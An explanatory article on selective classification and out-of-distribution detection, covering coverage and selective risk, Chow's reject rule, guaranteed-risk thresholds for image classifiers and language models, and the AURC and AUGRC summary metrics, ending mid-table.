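# Selective classification, out-of-distribution detection and the selective-generation curve

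## How a classifier that can abstain is defined and measured

Selective classification is the study of classifiers that may decline to answer. An ordinary classifier labels every input. If it sorts pet photographs into cats, dogs and rabbits, it will give one of those three labels even to a picture too dark to make out. A selective classifier can instead abstain and leave the case to a person or a more expensive system. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) describes a bank that scores loan applications. A wrong score loses the bank money or unjustly denies someone credit, so a human banker takes over the applications on which the model abstains. The idea goes back at least to 1957, when C. K. Chow worked on it for character recognition.

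Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is a related problem. An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same source as the classifier's training data, and OOD if it comes from a different one. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) gives the example of a car shown to a pet classifier. An OOD detector flags such inputs so that nobody relies on the classifier's answer. Selective classification and OOD detection both rank inputs by a score and refuse the low-scoring ones, often using the same score. Their targets differ, however, and a score that works well for one can work badly for the other.

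### Coverage and selective risk

The standard definition, which Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, apply to neural networks, makes a selective classifier a pair (f, g). The classifier f maps an input x to a label. The selection function g returns 1 to answer and 0 to abstain, and in practice it compares a confidence score κ(x) with a threshold θ:

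g(x) = 1 if κ(x) ≥ θ, and 0 otherwise

The most popular confidence score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability that the classifier gives to its top label. Two quantities then describe how the pair performs. Coverage is the share of inputs answered, and selective risk is the average loss on those inputs:

coverage = E[g(x)]

selective risk = E[loss(f(x), y) · g(x)] / coverage

Here y is the true label and E is the average over the inputs the system receives. Multiplying by g(x) removes the loss on refused inputs, and dividing by coverage makes the result an average over answered inputs. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, selective risk is the error rate on answered inputs, and selective accuracy is one minus that rate. The abstention rate is one minus coverage.

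A selective classifier can be evaluated on a test set of N inputs by ranking them by the classifier's confidence, highest first, and counting only the first i as answered. Coverage is i/N, and selective risk is the number of errors among those i answers, divided by i. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this form, in which coverage changes in steps of 1/N as long as no two confidence scores tie. Plotting accuracy, which is one minus selective risk, against coverage for every i gives the accuracy-coverage curve. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk instead, and the area under it (AURC) summarizes the curve in one number.

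Whoever deploys the system must still choose a point on the curve. Pugnana and colleagues distinguish two ways to pose this choice. One is to cap the selective risk and find the highest coverage within that cap. The other is to set a minimum coverage and find the lowest risk. In the second case, the threshold is usually set on held-out data. For example, if the system should answer 80% of inputs, the threshold is the score that 20% of the held-out inputs fall below.

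### Ten predictions

Suppose a classifier makes ten predictions. Ordered from most to least confident, they are right, right, right, wrong, right, right, right, wrong, right and wrong. The table shows selective accuracy as the classifier answers one more input at a time. The last column shows the same ten predictions under a perfect ranking, with all seven right answers ahead of the three wrong ones.

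| Coverage | Abstention rate | Answer added | Selective accuracy | With a perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | right | 100% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | right | 100% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | right | 100% | 100% |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | wrong | 75% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | right | 80% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | right | 83.3% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | right | 85.7% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | wrong | 75% | 87.5% |
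| 0.9 | 0.1 | right | 77.8% | 77.8% |
| 1.0 | 0 | wrong | 70% | 70% |

Accuracy is 70% when the classifier answers everything and 80% when it refuses the less confident half. As coverage increases, accuracy drops at 0.4 because the fourth-ranked answer is wrong, then rises for three steps as more correct answers are included. Errors near the top of the ranking matter most because they affect accuracy at more coverage levels. The mistake in fourth place counts at every coverage from 0.4 upwards, while the one in tenth place counts only at full coverage. For a user who tolerates a selective risk of 20%, the highest coverage available is 0.7.

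The perfect ranking stays at 100% until the right answers run out, at coverage 0.7. The eighth answer has to be a wrong one, which leaves seven right out of eight, or 87.5%. In general, if the classifier is right on a fraction a of all inputs, then at coverage c

highest possible selective accuracy = min(1, a/c)

In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) define the selective classification gap as the distance between this bound and the actual curve. In the example, the gap is 12.5 points at coverage 0.8 and zero at 0.9, where both rankings leave out a single wrong answer.

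Selective accuracy cannot exceed the classifier's overall accuracy divided by coverage, because the answered set cannot contain more right answers than the classifier produced. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, use this bound as a check to run before comparing confidence scores. They gave eight small language models the recorded symptoms of real patients and asked for a ranked list of diagnoses. On ultra-rare diseases, none of the eight put the correct diagnosis first in more than 4.6% of cases. Their selective accuracy at 10% coverage therefore cannot exceed 46%, and a hospital that wants 50% has to find a better model or relax its target. The larger frontier models in the same study reached 15.8% to 22.4%, which raises the ceiling at that coverage to 100%. How close they come to it depends on how well the confidence score ranks correct answers above wrong ones.

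Some authors put the abstention rate on the horizontal axis instead of coverage, which flips the curve left to right and reverses its slope. The point at coverage 0.8, for example, moves to 0.2. The error-reject curve in *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) uses this axis, as does the selective-generation curve, which shows the average quality of the generated texts that a system still displays.

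### Why only the order of the scores matters

The table omits confidence scores because the curve depends on their order, not their values. Halving every score, or squaring scores that lie between 0 and 1, leaves the ten predictions in the same order. The threshold for a given coverage changes, but the same inputs pass it. Geifman and El-Yaniv therefore require an ideal confidence score only to give a coherent ranking, and *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) also reduces the performance of a selective classifier to the quality of that ranking.

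This separates selective classification from calibration, and people often confuse the two. A score is calibrated if its values match the frequency of right answers, so that predictions with a score of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. Luo and colleagues point out that calibration is neither sufficient nor necessary for good selection. If all ten predictions in the example score 0.7, the scores are perfectly calibrated but useless for selection, because they don't distinguish one input from another. If the seven right answers score 0.02 and the three wrong ones 0.01, the scores are badly calibrated but rank the predictions perfectly. Calibration does make a threshold easier to interpret. With perfectly calibrated scores, a threshold of 0.8 keeps the error rate among the answers at or below 20%.

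Rabanser and Papernot tested the point on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Temperature scaling, a common recalibration method, divides the network's raw outputs by a constant before converting them to probabilities. It can reorder a few inputs because the conversion is not linear, but the effect is small. In their experiments, it improved calibration but left the gap largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks, which reorders the inputs, reduced the gap most. Histogram binning, another recalibration method, can even do harm, because it replaces a range of scores with a single value and so makes the choice among the tied inputs random.

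A common measure of a ranking by itself is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. That curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, explain the area more plainly as the chance that a random member of one group scores above a random member of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The example has seven right answers and three wrong ones, which make 21 pairs. The right answer has the higher score in 16 of them, so the AUROC is 16/21, or about 0.76. Hendrycks and Gimpel caution that the AUROC does not reflect the groups' relative sizes, which matters when one group is far larger than the other.

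### Inputs from a different source

An OOD detector is constructed in the same way as the selection function g. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) describes a detector that computes a score for each input, then labels the input in-distribution (ID) if the score reaches a threshold and OOD otherwise. The detector's AUROC is the chance that a random ID input scores above a random OOD input.

Inputs can depart from the training data in two ways. In a semantic shift, the input belongs to a class absent from the training data, like the car. In a covariate shift, the class is familiar but its appearance has changed, as in the step from natural images to cartoons that Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) mention in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Researchers divide semantic shifts into near-OOD inputs, which resemble the training data, and far-OOD inputs, which do not. For a classifier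 that tells apes from bears, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, count a meerkat as near-OOD and a photographed house number as far-OOD. For the pet classifier, a fox would be near-OOD and the car far-OOD. *COOkeD* (2025) instead distinguishes the two by type of shift, with near-OOD data differing from the training data only in their classes and far-OOD data also looking very different.

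Papers differ on whether a familiar class in an unfamiliar style counts as OOD. The standard setting in *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a widely used benchmark, covers only semantic shift, and *COOkeD* treats covariate-shifted inputs as ID on the grounds that a classifier should handle them. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, include covariate shift and show how hard it is to say where it begins. They brightened photographs from the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset in steps, and a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. None of these steps is an obvious boundary.

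### Two tasks that divide the inputs differently

OOD detection separates all ID inputs from OOD inputs, while selective classification separates right answers from wrong ones. Four inputs to the pet classifier show where the two tasks agree and conflict.

| Input and the classifier's answer | An ideal OOD detector | An ideal selective classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Clear photograph of a cat, "cat" | accepts | answers |
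| Blurred cat from the same collection as the training photographs, "rabbit" | accepts | abstains |
| Cartoon of a cat, "cat" | refuses, if covariate shift counts as OOD | answers |
| Photograph of a car, any label | refuses | abstains |

None of the classifier's labels is correct for the car, so any answer is an error and both tasks require a refusal. The cartoon cat belongs to a class the classifier has learned, so the answer may well be right, in which case an OOD detector rejects a correct prediction. The blurred cat is an ordinary ID input that is hard to classify. *Classification with Reject Option* separates the reasons for refusal in the same way, with ambiguity rejection for inputs whose label is unclear and novelty rejection for inputs from regions with little or no training data.

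Jaeger and colleagues distinguish an "outlier label", which depends only on the data, from a "failure label", which also depends on the classifier. A better pet classifier may be able to answer on the blurred cat instead of refusing, but it should still refuse the car.

Much of the difficulty comes from confusing uncertainty about which label is correct with uncertainty about whether the input is OOD, a distinction made by Li, Lu and colleagues. Many photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, show several objects, so classifiers are understandably unsure which label is correct. These photographs are ID, but scores based on that uncertainty separated them from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Conversely, a classifier of cats and dogs may very confidently label an airplane as a cat or dog if the airplane happens to share the features that distinguish the two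 animals.

Even a perfect OOD detector would miss some of a classifier's errors. Guérin and colleagues simulated one by using the true ID and OOD labels, and measured the share of a classifier's mistakes it caught. In 18 experiments with entirely new classes, the median share was below 93%. The mistakes it missed were all on ID inputs, which an OOD detector is supposed to accept.

The choice of task can also reverse a comparison between methods. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) compares MSP with GradNorm, a score designed for OOD detection, by the share of OOD images accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ID images. MSP was 27.54% worse when all ImageNet validation images counted as ID, but 16.55% better when only the correctly classified ones did. The classifier had mislabeled many of the ID images that MSP confused with OOD images.

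A deployed system usually has to refuse both the car and the misread cat. Xia and Bouganis named this combined task selective classification with OOD data (SCOD). *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) measures it by counting every accepted OOD input as an error and calculating coverage over the ID inputs alone. If one car scores high enough to join the eight answers at coverage 0.8 in the example above, coverage stays at 0.8, but selective accuracy drops from six out of eight (75%) to six out of nine (67%).

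Xia and Bouganis observe that a score doesn't need to distinguish wrong ID answers from OOD inputs, since the classifier should refuse both. Li, Sha and colleagues doubt that any single score can detect both well, and prefer two scores, each with its own threshold, one for whether the input is ID and one for whether to trust the predicted label. These positions are compatible, because a single decision to answer or refuse may have to rely on more than one score.

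## Refusing by softmax confidence with a guaranteed error rate

Chow's work on character recognition treated refusal as a decision with a price. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1957), Chow considered characters that worn printing or electrical noise had corrupted, and looked for the system with the lowest expected cost. In the simplest version a right answer costs nothing, an error costs 1 and a refusal costs d, a number between 0 and 1. If p is the probability that the top label is correct for a given input, then

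expected cost of answering = 1 − p

expected cost of refusing = d

Answering has a lower expected loss than refusing when 1 − p is less than d, so Chow's rule is to refuse when p is below 1 − d. At exactly 1 − d, the two choices have the same expected loss. Any label other than the top one has a lower probability and therefore a higher expected loss. The overall loss is an average over inputs, and the decision on one input doesn't affect the loss on another, so choosing the option with the lower expected loss for each input minimizes the overall loss.

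Suppose d is 0.2, which puts the threshold at 0.8. If a photograph has a 0.9 probability of showing a cat, answering "cat" has an expected loss of 0.1, half the loss from refusing. If a blurred photograph has a 0.6 probability of showing a rabbit, answering "rabbit" has an expected loss of 0.4, so the classifier should refuse. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule in a form that lets d vary by input.

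Often nobody can name a sensible cost d. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver, where it is hard to assign a cost to either the handover or the mistake. The alternatives are to cap the selective risk or to set a minimum coverage. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that all three formulations lead to the same strategy: give the label with the lowest expected loss, and refuse when that loss is above a threshold. Only the threshold differs. In the cost formulation, it equals d. With a cap on selective risk, it can be higher than the cap, because the cap applies to the average over answered inputs. A system with a 5% cap may answer an input that has a 12% chance of error if enough easy inputs bring the average down.

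These results assume the true probabilities are known, but a classifier only has estimates. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when those estimates contain errors. The rule also assumes that every input belongs to a known class, and the optimal rule changes when OOD inputs are present.

### One score for errors and unfamiliar inputs

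Hendrycks and Gimpel found that MSP is a poor estimate of the p in Chow's rule. A softmax layer exponentiates the network's raw outputs before turning them into probabilities, so a small change in one output can shift the probabilities a lot. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average MSP was 91%. On digits that the classifier got wrong, the average was 86%. With a threshold of 0.8, Chow's rule would accept the classifier's answers on many of these inputs.

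MSP's ranking of inputs was far better than its values. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested how well MSP detects errors and OOD inputs. For the OOD tests, they gave the digit classifier letters, other handwritten characters, small black-and-white photographs and noise, and they gave the two CIFAR classifiers noise and photographs of scenes.

| Training data | Error rate | AUROC, right against wrong answers | AUROC, ID against OOD inputs |
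|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.69% | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.96% | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7% | 0.87 | 0.90 |

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed MSP as a baseline for both tasks. It needs no extra training and no examples of OOD inputs.

Their experiments on text already showed that MSP can do better at one of the two tasks than at the other. For a classifier of film reviews, its AUROC was 0.82 for detecting the classifier's errors and 0.94 for detecting reviews from other sources. For a newsgroup classifier trained on 15 topics, it was 0.89 for errors and 0.75 for posts on five topics left out of training. The gap was widest for a program that labels each word's part of speech, trained on the *Wall Street Journal*. MSP had an AUROC of 0.96 for the program's errors, 0.80 for words from tweets and 0.61 for words from weblogs. Weblogs are closer in style to newspaper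 prose than tweets are, which makes them the harder near-OOD case.

### Choosing the threshold on held-out data

If softmax values are unreliable as probabilities but useful as a ranking, the threshold has to come from somewhere else. Geifman and El-Yaniv took it from labelled data in 2017. Their algorithm, selection with guaranteed risk (SGR), needs a trained classifier, a confidence score, a target error rate r* and a small number δ, the confidence parameter. It also needs m labelled examples held out from the classifier's training. The search then runs as follows:

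1. Sort the m examples by confidence and use the score of the middle one as a trial threshold.
2. Count the examples that pass the threshold, n, and the errors among them, k.
3. Calculate an upper bound b on the true error rate from n and k.
4. If b is below r*, lower the threshold so that more inputs pass. Otherwise raise it. Go back to step 2, halving the range each time.

With 5,000 examples the search takes 13 steps, the logarithm of m to base 2, rounded up. The bound b is the solution of

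Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(n, j) · bʲ · (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ / (number of steps)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j answers out of n. The left-hand side is the probability of seeing k errors or fewer in n answers if the true error rate is b. At any rate higher than b, so few errors would be even less likely. The bound is thus the highest error rate that the held-out results leave plausible, with δ setting how strict "plausible" is.

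With no errors, the sum reduces to (1 − b)ⁿ, so the bound is easy to work out by hand. With a single trial threshold and δ = 0.001, a hundred error-free answers give a bound of 6.7%, and a thousand give 0.7%. Certifying an error rate of 2% takes at least 342 error-free answers. Dividing δ by the number of steps corrects for trying several thresholds, any of which might look good by luck. With 13 steps, the minimum rises to 469.

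The confidence parameter δ applies to the draw of held-out examples. If many teams each collected their own sample and ran the search with δ = 0.001, fewer than one in a thousand should end up with a threshold whose true selective risk exceeds its bound. This doesn't mean that each answer has a 99.9% chance of being right. It also doesn't limit the error rate in any particular batch of answers, which can exceed the true rate by chance.

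Geifman and El-Yaniv used δ = 0.001 throughout. They split each dataset's validation images in half and used one half to choose the threshold and the other to test it. Each half had about 5,000 images for CIFAR and 25,000 for ImageNet. VGG-16 and ResNet-50 are standard image networks. In the top-5 task, an answer counts as right if the correct label is among the network's five highest-ranked labels.

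| Task and network | Target error rate | Error rate on test images | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 1% | 0.92% | 78.6% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 5% | 4.86% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 2% | 1.87% | 21.3% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 10% | 9.38% | 59.5% |
| ImageNet top-5, VGG-16 | 2% | 1.79% | 53.5% |
| ImageNet top-5, ResNet-50 | 2% | 1.89% | 59.4% |
| ImageNet top-1, ResNet-50 | 2% | 1.64% | 25.9% |

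The main result is the sixth row, a 2% error rate guaranteed with probability 99.9% at almost 60% coverage. The error rate on the threshold-setting half was 1.81%, so the guarantee needed a margin of only about 0.2 points for bad luck. Most of the lost coverage comes from the classifier and its ranking rather than from the guarantee. The same type of network could answer 78.6% of CIFAR-10 images at a 1% error rate, but only 21.3% of CIFAR-100 images at 2%.

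The bound holds for any confidence score, even a bad one, because the calculation uses only the counts n and k. A bad score leads to low coverage, or to a search that ends with b still above the target. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared MSP with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network many times with random parts switched off and measures how much the output varies. The two performed almost identically on CIFAR. On ImageNet, at 60% coverage in the top-1 task, MSP had an error rate of 10% and dropout had an error rate of more than 20%.

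### Training the refusal rule with the classifier

SGR chooses which inputs to refuse only after the network has been trained to answer all of them. A network trained with the option of skipping 30% of inputs might use its capacity differently. *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) compares this to an exam in which students answer five questions out of ten. A student who prepares only the five easiest topics may well do better than one who studies all ten.

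SelectiveNet has one shared body with three outputs. One predicts the label. Another produces a number between 0 and 1 that decides whether to answer. Training minimizes the selective risk, plus a penalty whenever coverage c̄ is below the target c:

selective loss = selective risk + λ · max(0, c − c̄)²

The weight λ was 32 in the experiments. The third output learns to label every training example and is not used after training. Without it, the network could ignore the hard examples from the start and would settle on a subset before learning useful features. The ordinary loss on this output counts for half of the total loss.

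On CIFAR-10, SelectiveNet had a lower error rate than an MSP threshold at every coverage below 100%. Its error was 2.43% at 90% coverage and 0.32% at 70%, compared with 2.89% and 0.42% for MSP. Each target coverage required a separately trained network. The coverage penalty used in training wasn't enough to achieve the target. A network trained for 75% coverage answered 80% of test images, so Geifman and El-Yaniv reset the threshold on unlabelled held-out images.

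That advantage did not hold up well in a wider comparison. Pugnana and colleagues tested 18 methods on 44 datasets, 20 of images and 24 of tables, at coverages from 70% to 99%. The best-ranked method at every coverage was an ensemble of ten networks that used their average MSP as its confidence score. Plain MSP from one network did nearly as well. On datasets with more than two classes, at 70% coverage, the ensemble's error rate averaged 11.7% of the rate from always guessing the most common class, and plain MSP's averaged 12.7%. On two-class datasets the figures were 36.5% and 36.3%.

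Most of the differences were not statistically significant. Depending on coverage, 8 to 14 methods tied for first place. SelectiveNet was significantly worse than the leaders at least once, but plain MSP never was. Training the refusal rule can help on a given dataset, as it did on CIFAR-10, but the benchmark gives no reason to expect an improvement in general.

Pugnana and colleagues also ran SGR on 16 of the methods. With easy targets, it worked for all of them. When the target was a tenth of the error rate from guessing the most common class, the MSP ensemble's error rate averaged 32% of the target, and it answered 48% of inputs. One of the trained methods, which uses a second model to predict the classifier's loss, had an average error rate almost three times the target. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits the true error rate to the bound that the search returns. With a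 poor ranking, that bound can be far above the error rate the user asked for.

### Inputs from a different source

The binomial calculation assumes that the held-out answers are independent draws from the same source as future inputs. If the source changes, k and n no longer describe the population the system serves.

A change in the proportions of easy and hard inputs alone can break the guarantee. Suppose the classifier is wrong on 1% of the easy inputs that pass the threshold and 9% of the hard ones. If the answered inputs in the held-out data are half easy and half hard, the overall error rate is 5%. If hard inputs later make up four fifths of those answered, it rises to 7.4%, although neither the classifier nor the threshold has changed. Inputs from unknown classes can raise the error rate further, because every answer to them is wrong. If one answered input in ten is a car, the pet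 classifier's selective risk is at least 10%, whatever rate SGR certified on pets.

A confidence threshold might still catch such inputs, but the guarantee doesn't ensure it. Pugnana and colleagues fed the classifiers images made of random pixels. An ideal selective classifier would refuse all of them, but none of the methods did so on every dataset. The MSP ensemble answered 70% of the noise images on average when its threshold was set for 99% coverage of normal inputs, and 22% when it was set for 70% coverage. The method that refused the most noise was an ensemble that ranks inputs by the entropy of its output, which measures how widely the probability is spread over the labels. But on normal inputs it had a significantly higher error rate than the leading methods at one or more coverages.

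### Guarantees for language models

The same calculation works for a language model that answers questions, given a score for each answer and a way to mark answers as right or wrong. *COIN* (2025) picks the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping the Clopper–Pearson bound on the error rate within the target. Clopper–Pearson is the usual name in statistics for the bound that Geifman and El-Yaniv found by solving their equation.

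Dong and Shinnou (2026) take a similar approach in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, with a method called CIC. The model answers each question ten times, and CIC's score, semantic entropy, measures how much the answers differ in meaning. CIC could use any other score instead, including a model's own rating of its answer. It assumes that the calibration questions and future questions are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, and that the model and its settings stay fixed.

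Dong and Shinnou tested seven models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, and TriviaQA, where the model writes its own answer. They repeated each experiment on 100 random splits of the questions into calibration and test sets. The table shows TriviaQA results for five of the models, using the Clopper–Pearson bound. Coverage is averaged over the splits in which the method found a threshold.

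| Model | Error rate at full coverage | Coverage, 5% target | Splits with no threshold, 5% target | Coverage, 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 62.1% | 0 of 100 | 99.9% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 11.5% | 71.6% | 0 of 100 | 93.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.5% | 39.0% | 4 of 100 | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3% | 23.8% | 34 of 100 | 51.7% |
| Vicuna-7B | 16.9% | 29.9% | 99 of 100 | 56.7% |

The LLaMA model makes more errors than the largest Qwen model but can answer more questions at the 5% target, presumably because semantic entropy ranks its answers better. Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler bound, which adds √(ln(1/δ)/2n) to the observed error rate, but at the 5% target it yielded no threshold in any of the 100 splits for six of the seven models.

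Some details weaken the guarantee in practice. It covers the whole procedure, including runs that find no threshold, so it doesn't separately cover the runs that find one. On CommonsenseQA with the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna model, the procedure found a threshold for the 5% target in only 14 splits, and the error rate in those averaged 5.5%. The theorem also requires a list of K thresholds chosen in advance, each tested at δ/K. The experiments instead tried every score in the calibration data at the full δ. Dong and Shinnou justify this by fixed-sequence testing, which must stop at the first failure, but their published algorithm continues to the end. The guarantee also applies only to the error rate as marked. On TriviaQA, an answer counted as right if its sentence similarity to the reference was at least 0.6, so a wrong answer in similar words could pass.

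In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested how a change in the mix of questions affects the error rate. They used ARC Challenge, a set of 1,172 multiple-choice science questions, with a target error rate of 10% and δ = 0.05. Their score ranks questions by the probability of the chosen option, which gives the same order as MSP. They set the threshold on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested it on a mix in which half were hard. The error rate exceeded 10% in 47% of 500 trials for Qwen3-4B, 32% for Llama-3.1-8B and 15% for Gemma-3-4B.

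These difficulty levels came from the model's own confidence, so shifting towards hard questions necessarily meant shifting towards low confidence. When Salem and colleagues defined difficulty by a different model's confidence, the failure rates were between 31% and 39%. Changing the prompt did even more damage. When the prompt asked Qwen3-4B to reason step by step, the old threshold gave an error rate of 20.3%. Resetting the threshold using answers to the new prompt lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67% to 36%.

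The proposed remedy, HG-CRC, sets a threshold for each group in a hierarchy, such as all questions, then subjects, then difficulty levels within a subject. It divides δ by the number of groups so that all the bounds hold simultaneously. It first tests a question against the threshold for its most specific group and, if the question fails, against the threshold for the next broader group. Each broader threshold is set using only questions that the narrower ones left unanswered, since it will be applied only to such questions. The strict proof covers a version that uses separate calibration data at each level. The version in the main experiments reuses the same data, which makes the guarantee somewhat looser.

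When test questions came from the same mix as the calibration questions, HG-CRC reduced the share of trials with an error rate above the 10% target from 11% to zero for Qwen3-4B and from 9% to zero for Llama-3.1-8B. Coverage fell from 85% to 48% for Qwen and from 70% to 48% for Llama. The original 11% and 9% are surprising, since δ was 5% and the question mix had not changed. The Clopper–Pearson bound is valid for any sample size, so the small calibration set of about 586 questions, which Salem and colleagues blame, is an unlikely cause. More likely causes are chance variation in an equally small test set and a search over 100 thresholds without a correction for multiple testing.

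Most of HG-CRC's advantage comes from answering less often. When Salem and colleagues tried a single threshold with the same coverage, it controlled the worst group's error rate as well as HG-CRC did in five of six comparisons. But setting that threshold requires knowing the right coverage beforehand, which HG-CRC determines automatically.

Neither approach helps a model that is too weak for the target error rate. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test with ten options per question, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B were wrong more than 56% of the time, and no threshold could guarantee a 10% error rate on a useful share of questions.

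Each new source of questions requires new labels for calibration. Certifying an error rate of at most 10% with δ = 0.05 requires at least 29 error-free answers, so when Salem and colleagues used only 25 labelled ARC questions to calibrate Llama-3.1-8B, it could not answer any test questions. With 50 labelled questions it answered 28% of the test questions, and with 500 it answered 70%. Group thresholds have the same limit, because each one needs labelled examples from its own group, and these are unavailable for a kind of input that has not yet appeared.

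## Reducing the curve to one number

SGR and its successors choose a threshold for one system with one target. Researchers who compare confidence scores for general use have no target yet, and risk-coverage curves often cross, with one score better at low coverage and another at high coverage, so they reduce each curve to a single number. Every such number weights some errors more than others, so two sensible choices can rank the same methods differently.

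### Averaging selective risk

The most common number is the AURC, which Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv introduced in 2018. On a test set of N inputs, it is the average selective risk over the N coverage levels:

AURC = (1/N) · Σ (from i = 1 to N) (errors among the i most confident answers) / i

In the ten-prediction example, the fourth, eighth and tenth answers are wrong. The selective risks are 0, 0, 0, 0.25, 0.2, 0.167, 0.143, 0.25, 0.222 and 0.3, and their mean, the AURC, is 0.153. Ranking the same answers at random would give an average AURC of 0.3, the error rate at full coverage.

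The loss doesn't have to be a count of errors. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) points out that accuracy is often a poor measure when one class is far more common than the others, or when a model labels individual pixels. Similar averages include Selective-AUC, for a language model's answers, and DS-AURC, for test data that include OOD inputs.

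AURC depends on the classifier's accuracy as well as on its ranking. A classifier that is right 99% of the time has an AURC of about 0.01 even if it ranks its answers at random. Excess AURC is meant to remove this advantage by subtracting the AURC that a perfect ranking of the same answers would have. In the example, a perfect ranking has an AURC of 0.065, which leaves an excess of 0.088. This excess is also the average selective classification gap over the ten coverage levels.

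The subtraction doesn't remove the effect of accuracy completely. For a classifier that is right on a fraction a of a large test set,

AURC of a random ranking = 1 − a

AURC of a perfect ranking = 1 − a + a · ln a

A random ranking has an excess AURC of −a · ln a, where a is the classifier's accuracy. This is 0.25 at 70% accuracy and 0.095 at 90%. Both rankings have an AUROC of 0.5, but the second looks more than twice as good by excess AURC.

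### Averaging the share of inputs answered wrongly

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that selective risk is the wrong quantity to average. It is the chance that an answer is wrong, given that the system has answered. A patient whose scan the system has just accepted needs to know exactly that. A general comparison also has to count the inputs that the system will refuse, so Traub and colleagues use the chance that an input is both answered and wrong. This generalized risk equals selective risk times coverage. Its average over the coverage levels is the AUGRC, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve:

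AUGRC = (1/N) · Σ (from i = 1 to N) (errors among the i most confident answers) / N

In the example, the generalized risks are 0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, and the AUGRC is 0.11. This means that, averaged over the ten coverage levels, the system answers 11% of all inputs wrongly. With a perfect ranking, it would answer 6% wrongly.

For large test sets, AUGRC follows from accuracy a and AUROC alone:

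AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a · (1 − a) + (1 − a)² / 2

The second term is the AUGRC of a perfect ranking, and the first is what ranking errors add to it. With an accuracy of 0.7 and an AUROC of 16/21 (about 0.76), the formula gives 0.05 + 0.045 = 0.095. This is less than 0.11 because the formula integrates a smooth curve instead of averaging ten levels. The difference shrinks as the test set grows.

Traub and colleagues interpret AUGRC as the probability that, on two randomly drawn inputs, the classifier is either wrong on both or wrong on one and more confident in that answer than in its correct answer on the other. This probability is actually twice the AUGRC. For a classifier that is always wrong, the probability is 1 but the AUGRC is 1/2.

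### Which errors count most

An error at position t in the ranking counts at every coverage level from t/N upwards. At each of these levels it adds 1/i to the selective risk but only 1/N to the generalized risk. Its total contributions are

to AURC: (1/t + 1/(t + 1) + … + 1/N) / N

to AUGRC: (N − t + 1) / N²

The published version of the second formula has a minus sign before the 1. This is evidently a misprint, since it would give an error in last place a negative weight. With ten predictions, the contributions are as follows.

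| Position of the error | Added to AURC | Added to AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.293 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.193 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.110 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 0.034 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.01 |

AURC and AUGRC give nearly the same weight to errors in the lower half of the ranking, but AURC gives more weight to those at the top. This difference grows with the size of the test set. Among 10,000 predictions, an error in first place adds as much to AURC as almost ten errors at random positions, and as much to AUGRC as two.

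AUROC drops by the same amount each time an error moves above one more correct answer, whether at the top of the ranking or the bottom. It doesn't depend on the number of errors, so a classifier with 60% accuracy can have the same AUROC as one with 99%.

The next table applies all the measures to four classifiers, each with ten predictions. Classifier A is the original example.

| Classifier | Positions of the errors | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | Excess AURC | AUGRC |
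|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 8, 10 | 70% | 0.76 | 0.153 | 0.088 | 0.11 |
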